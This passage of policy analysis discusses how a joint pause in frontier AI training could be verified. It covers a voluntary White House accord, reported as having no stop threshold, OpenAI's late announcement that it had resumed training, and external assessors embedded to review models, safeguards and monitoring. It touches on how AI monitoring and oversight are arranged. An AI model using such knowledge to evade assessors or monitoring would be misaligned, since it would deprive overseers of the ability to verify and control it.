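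The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, does not seem to provide such a test. Its reported terms cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Reports of the accord mention no threshold at which the companies must stop, and it is voluntary. An auditor could help to show that a company had reached a threshold, but the companies would first have to agree on the threshold and on what to do when one of them reached it.

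Developers in a joint pause would also need to know when the others stopped and restarted. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but announced it only on 23 October. A delay like this could make each developer suspect that its rivals had already resumed training.

Outside assessors could reduce this problem. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They would work under rules for settling disputes and publishing results. To support a joint pause, assessors like these would need to be inside every participating company and have the right to tell the other companies immediately if training resumed.
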